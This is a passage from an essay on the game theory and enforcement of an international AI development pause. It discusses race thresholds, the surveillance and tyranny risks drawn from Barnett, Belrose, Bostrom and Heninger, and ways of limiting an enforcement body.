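*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/*σ*)) × *q* − 1

where *q* is the chance that its rival wins if both pause.

If two equal states both pause, with *W* at 1 and *σ* at 0.1, each has a 50% chance of winning. A state that races against a pausing rival raises its chance to 82%, but 15% of its victories end in disaster. Racing is still worthwhile if *C* is below about 1.6, so both states race. If *C* is above about 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does. Between those levels, each state prefers to do what its rival does. Roussel and colleagues call this a problem of trust. Inspections would help most here because they can show each state that the other has stopped.

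A smaller winner's advantage makes a pause easier to keep. With *W* at 0.7, the lower threshold falls from 1.6 to about 0.8. A large lead makes a pause harder to keep. If one state would win a race 90% of the time, its rival will keep a pause only if *C* is at least about 3.7, because racing is its best chance of catching up. When *C* is between about 1 and 3.7, the leader pauses and the rival races.

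None of these thresholds is high for a government that thinks losing control could mean extinction. Roussel and colleagues argue that such fears are growing, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023. This is reasonable evidence of concern, but it doesn't show that any government is concerned enough to give up a lead.

The model's weakest assumption is that a mutual pause is a slower, perfectly safe race that one side still wins. In a real pause, nobody would build superintelligence, so neither side would win. If the pause instead preserved the present balance of power, and each side valued this at half a victory, two equal states would have the same threshold as before. But a state with a 90% chance of winning would be tempted to break the pause unless *C* was at least about 2.3, while its weaker rival would be glad to keep it.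 Under the original assumption, the leader would keep a mutual pause however small *C* was. Inspectors who relied on the published model might therefore watch the weaker state when the leader has more reason to break the pause.

The model also leaves out detection and punishment. A state would have less reason to race if it expected inspectors to catch it before it gained much of a lead. The threat of sanctions would reduce that incentive further. With good enforcement, states that feared superintelligence less could still keep a pause.

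### Would enforcement lead to tyranny?

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett compares countries that might break a pause to tax havens. Most governments would gain if every country taxed capital properly, but they can't stop a few from attracting money with low taxes, and a country could gain far more by developing AI. Barnett also expects AI with human abilities to become cheap eventually, since the human brain runs on only 12 watts. On one estimate, training such a system might take only 10²⁴ FLOP, which cost roughly $1 million in 2023. To maintain a pause, governments would then have to monitor a great many people. The resulting distrust might outlast the pause, just as communist rule still affects politics in eastern Germany long after the Berlin Wall fell.

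Belrose fears that a global government strong enough to enforce a pause could become a permanent tyranny, and counts that as an existential catastrophe in its own right. Unlike a national dictatorship, a worldwide one would have no foreign rivals, and its people would have no other country to flee to.

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* explains why some people might accept such powers anyway. He imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, that would be about 8,000 people worldwide. Police would have to stop every one of them before they acted, and no country could opt out. Bostrom argues that civilisation would need far stronger policing within countries to deal with dangers like this, and far stronger international governance to deal with others, such as a weapon that rewards whichever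 government strikes first.

Bostrom shows how far policing might go by describing a world in which everyone wears a camera and microphone that software monitors constantly. If this cost $140 per person per year, it would take less than 1% of the world's income. He does not endorse the idea or give an overall verdict on whether the benefits of such powers would outweigh the dangers. A government could build the system and leave it switched off until a crisis, but Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" because a later government could turn it on. He adds that a system designed carefully in calm times might be less dangerous than one built in a rush during a crisis.

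AI is not yet like the home-made bomb, because frontier training requires thousands of chips. As long as that remains true, governments mainly need to control one another and a few large companies. If training became cheap enough for individuals, governments would need the kind of policing that Bostrom describes. MIRI's restrictions on research are meant to prevent this by closely monitoring several thousand specialists, so that the whole population doesn't have to be monitored.

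MIRI also argues that racing carries a greater risk of tyranny than pausing. If a company built an obedient superintelligence, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. That is a good reason to fear a race, but it doesn't make the enforcement body any less dangerous.

Jeffrey Heninger, who studied nuclear power and geoengineering for AI Impacts, doubts that a long pause would need a police state. The American nuclear industry stalled after 1978, with almost no new reactors started and finished over the next 45 years, while the rest of society carried on much as before. Someone told in 1978 about the coming stall might have predicted a nuclear war or a dictatorship.

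Heninger argues that ordinary regulation can enforce a global pause because invention depends on a few places with skilled people, investors and reliable laws. When regulators stifle an industry in one of those places, it often doesn't move elsewhere. Copying an existing technology is much easier than inventing one, so regulators have a better chance of preventing an invention than of stopping its spread. His examples cover about 50 years, and he considers them useful evidence about a pause of a century but not one of a thousand years. He doesn't think a police state would last that long either, because its rulers would have to persuade each new generation to maintain it.

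Heninger's cases show that a technology can stall for decades without tyranny, but none of those technologies had both AI's rapidly falling costs and its large rewards for cheating. Unlike a reactor, AI software can also be sent over the internet. Heninger expects improvements in AI methods to slow dramatically during a long pause, as money and talent move to other industries. If he is right, governments could leave the limit on unregistered clusters near 16 H100s for many years, and ordinary inspectors could handle most of the enforcement. If methods kept improving threefold a year, Barnett's fear would become realistic within a few years. At the start, the powers over chips would resemble nuclear inspection, so Hanson's description fits the later years of a long pause better than its beginning. But the restrictions on research and the right to attack other countries would be alarming from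 the first day.

### Limits on the enforcers

Governments could limit an enforcement body in several ways, each suited to a different danger.

| Danger | Limit that helps | Its weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Officials use chip records or interviews to spy on critics or business rivals | A narrow remit, with a ban on any other use of the information | Better training methods give officials a reason to widen the remit |
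| Officials wrongly punish a researcher or close a lawful laboratory | Independent courts that hear cases quickly | Judges may have to rely on secret evidence they can't easily check |
| The powers continue after the danger has passed | An expiry date for each power | A deadlock could end a power that people still need |
| One government takes over the body | Shared control, so that several governments must approve an order | One government can block urgent action |

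MIRI's draft has a fairly narrow remit and divides control between the United States and China. But it has no expiry date, and disputes go to the Executive Council instead of a court. Shared control would protect the two countries from each other but would do little for smaller countries if the two agreed to abuse their powers. A court that any member could use would protect them better, if the United States and China obeyed its rulings.

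Expiry dates could apply to only part of the pause. Governments could let the power to interview and track researchers lapse every two years unless they renewed it, while the cap on training continued. If few people had tried to break the rules, the researchers would get their privacy back without anyone having to decide that superintelligence was safe.

Licences built into chips need shared control most of all, because whoever issued them could shut down much of the world's computing. Governments could design the licensing system to require digital signatures from several of them for each licence. Bostrom suggests something similar for surveillance. Several independent parties would have to consent before the surveillance system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular task.

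None of these limits would help much if keeping the pause required watching every home computer, because that surveillance would be lawful, within the remit and approved by every government. Governments could set a firmer limit by agreeing at the start never to monitor anything smaller than, for example, a single H100, even if the pause then became impossible to enforce. Citizens would know how far the surveillance could go, but so would anyone hoping to train a forbidden model, and they would only have to wait until a single chip was enough to train one.
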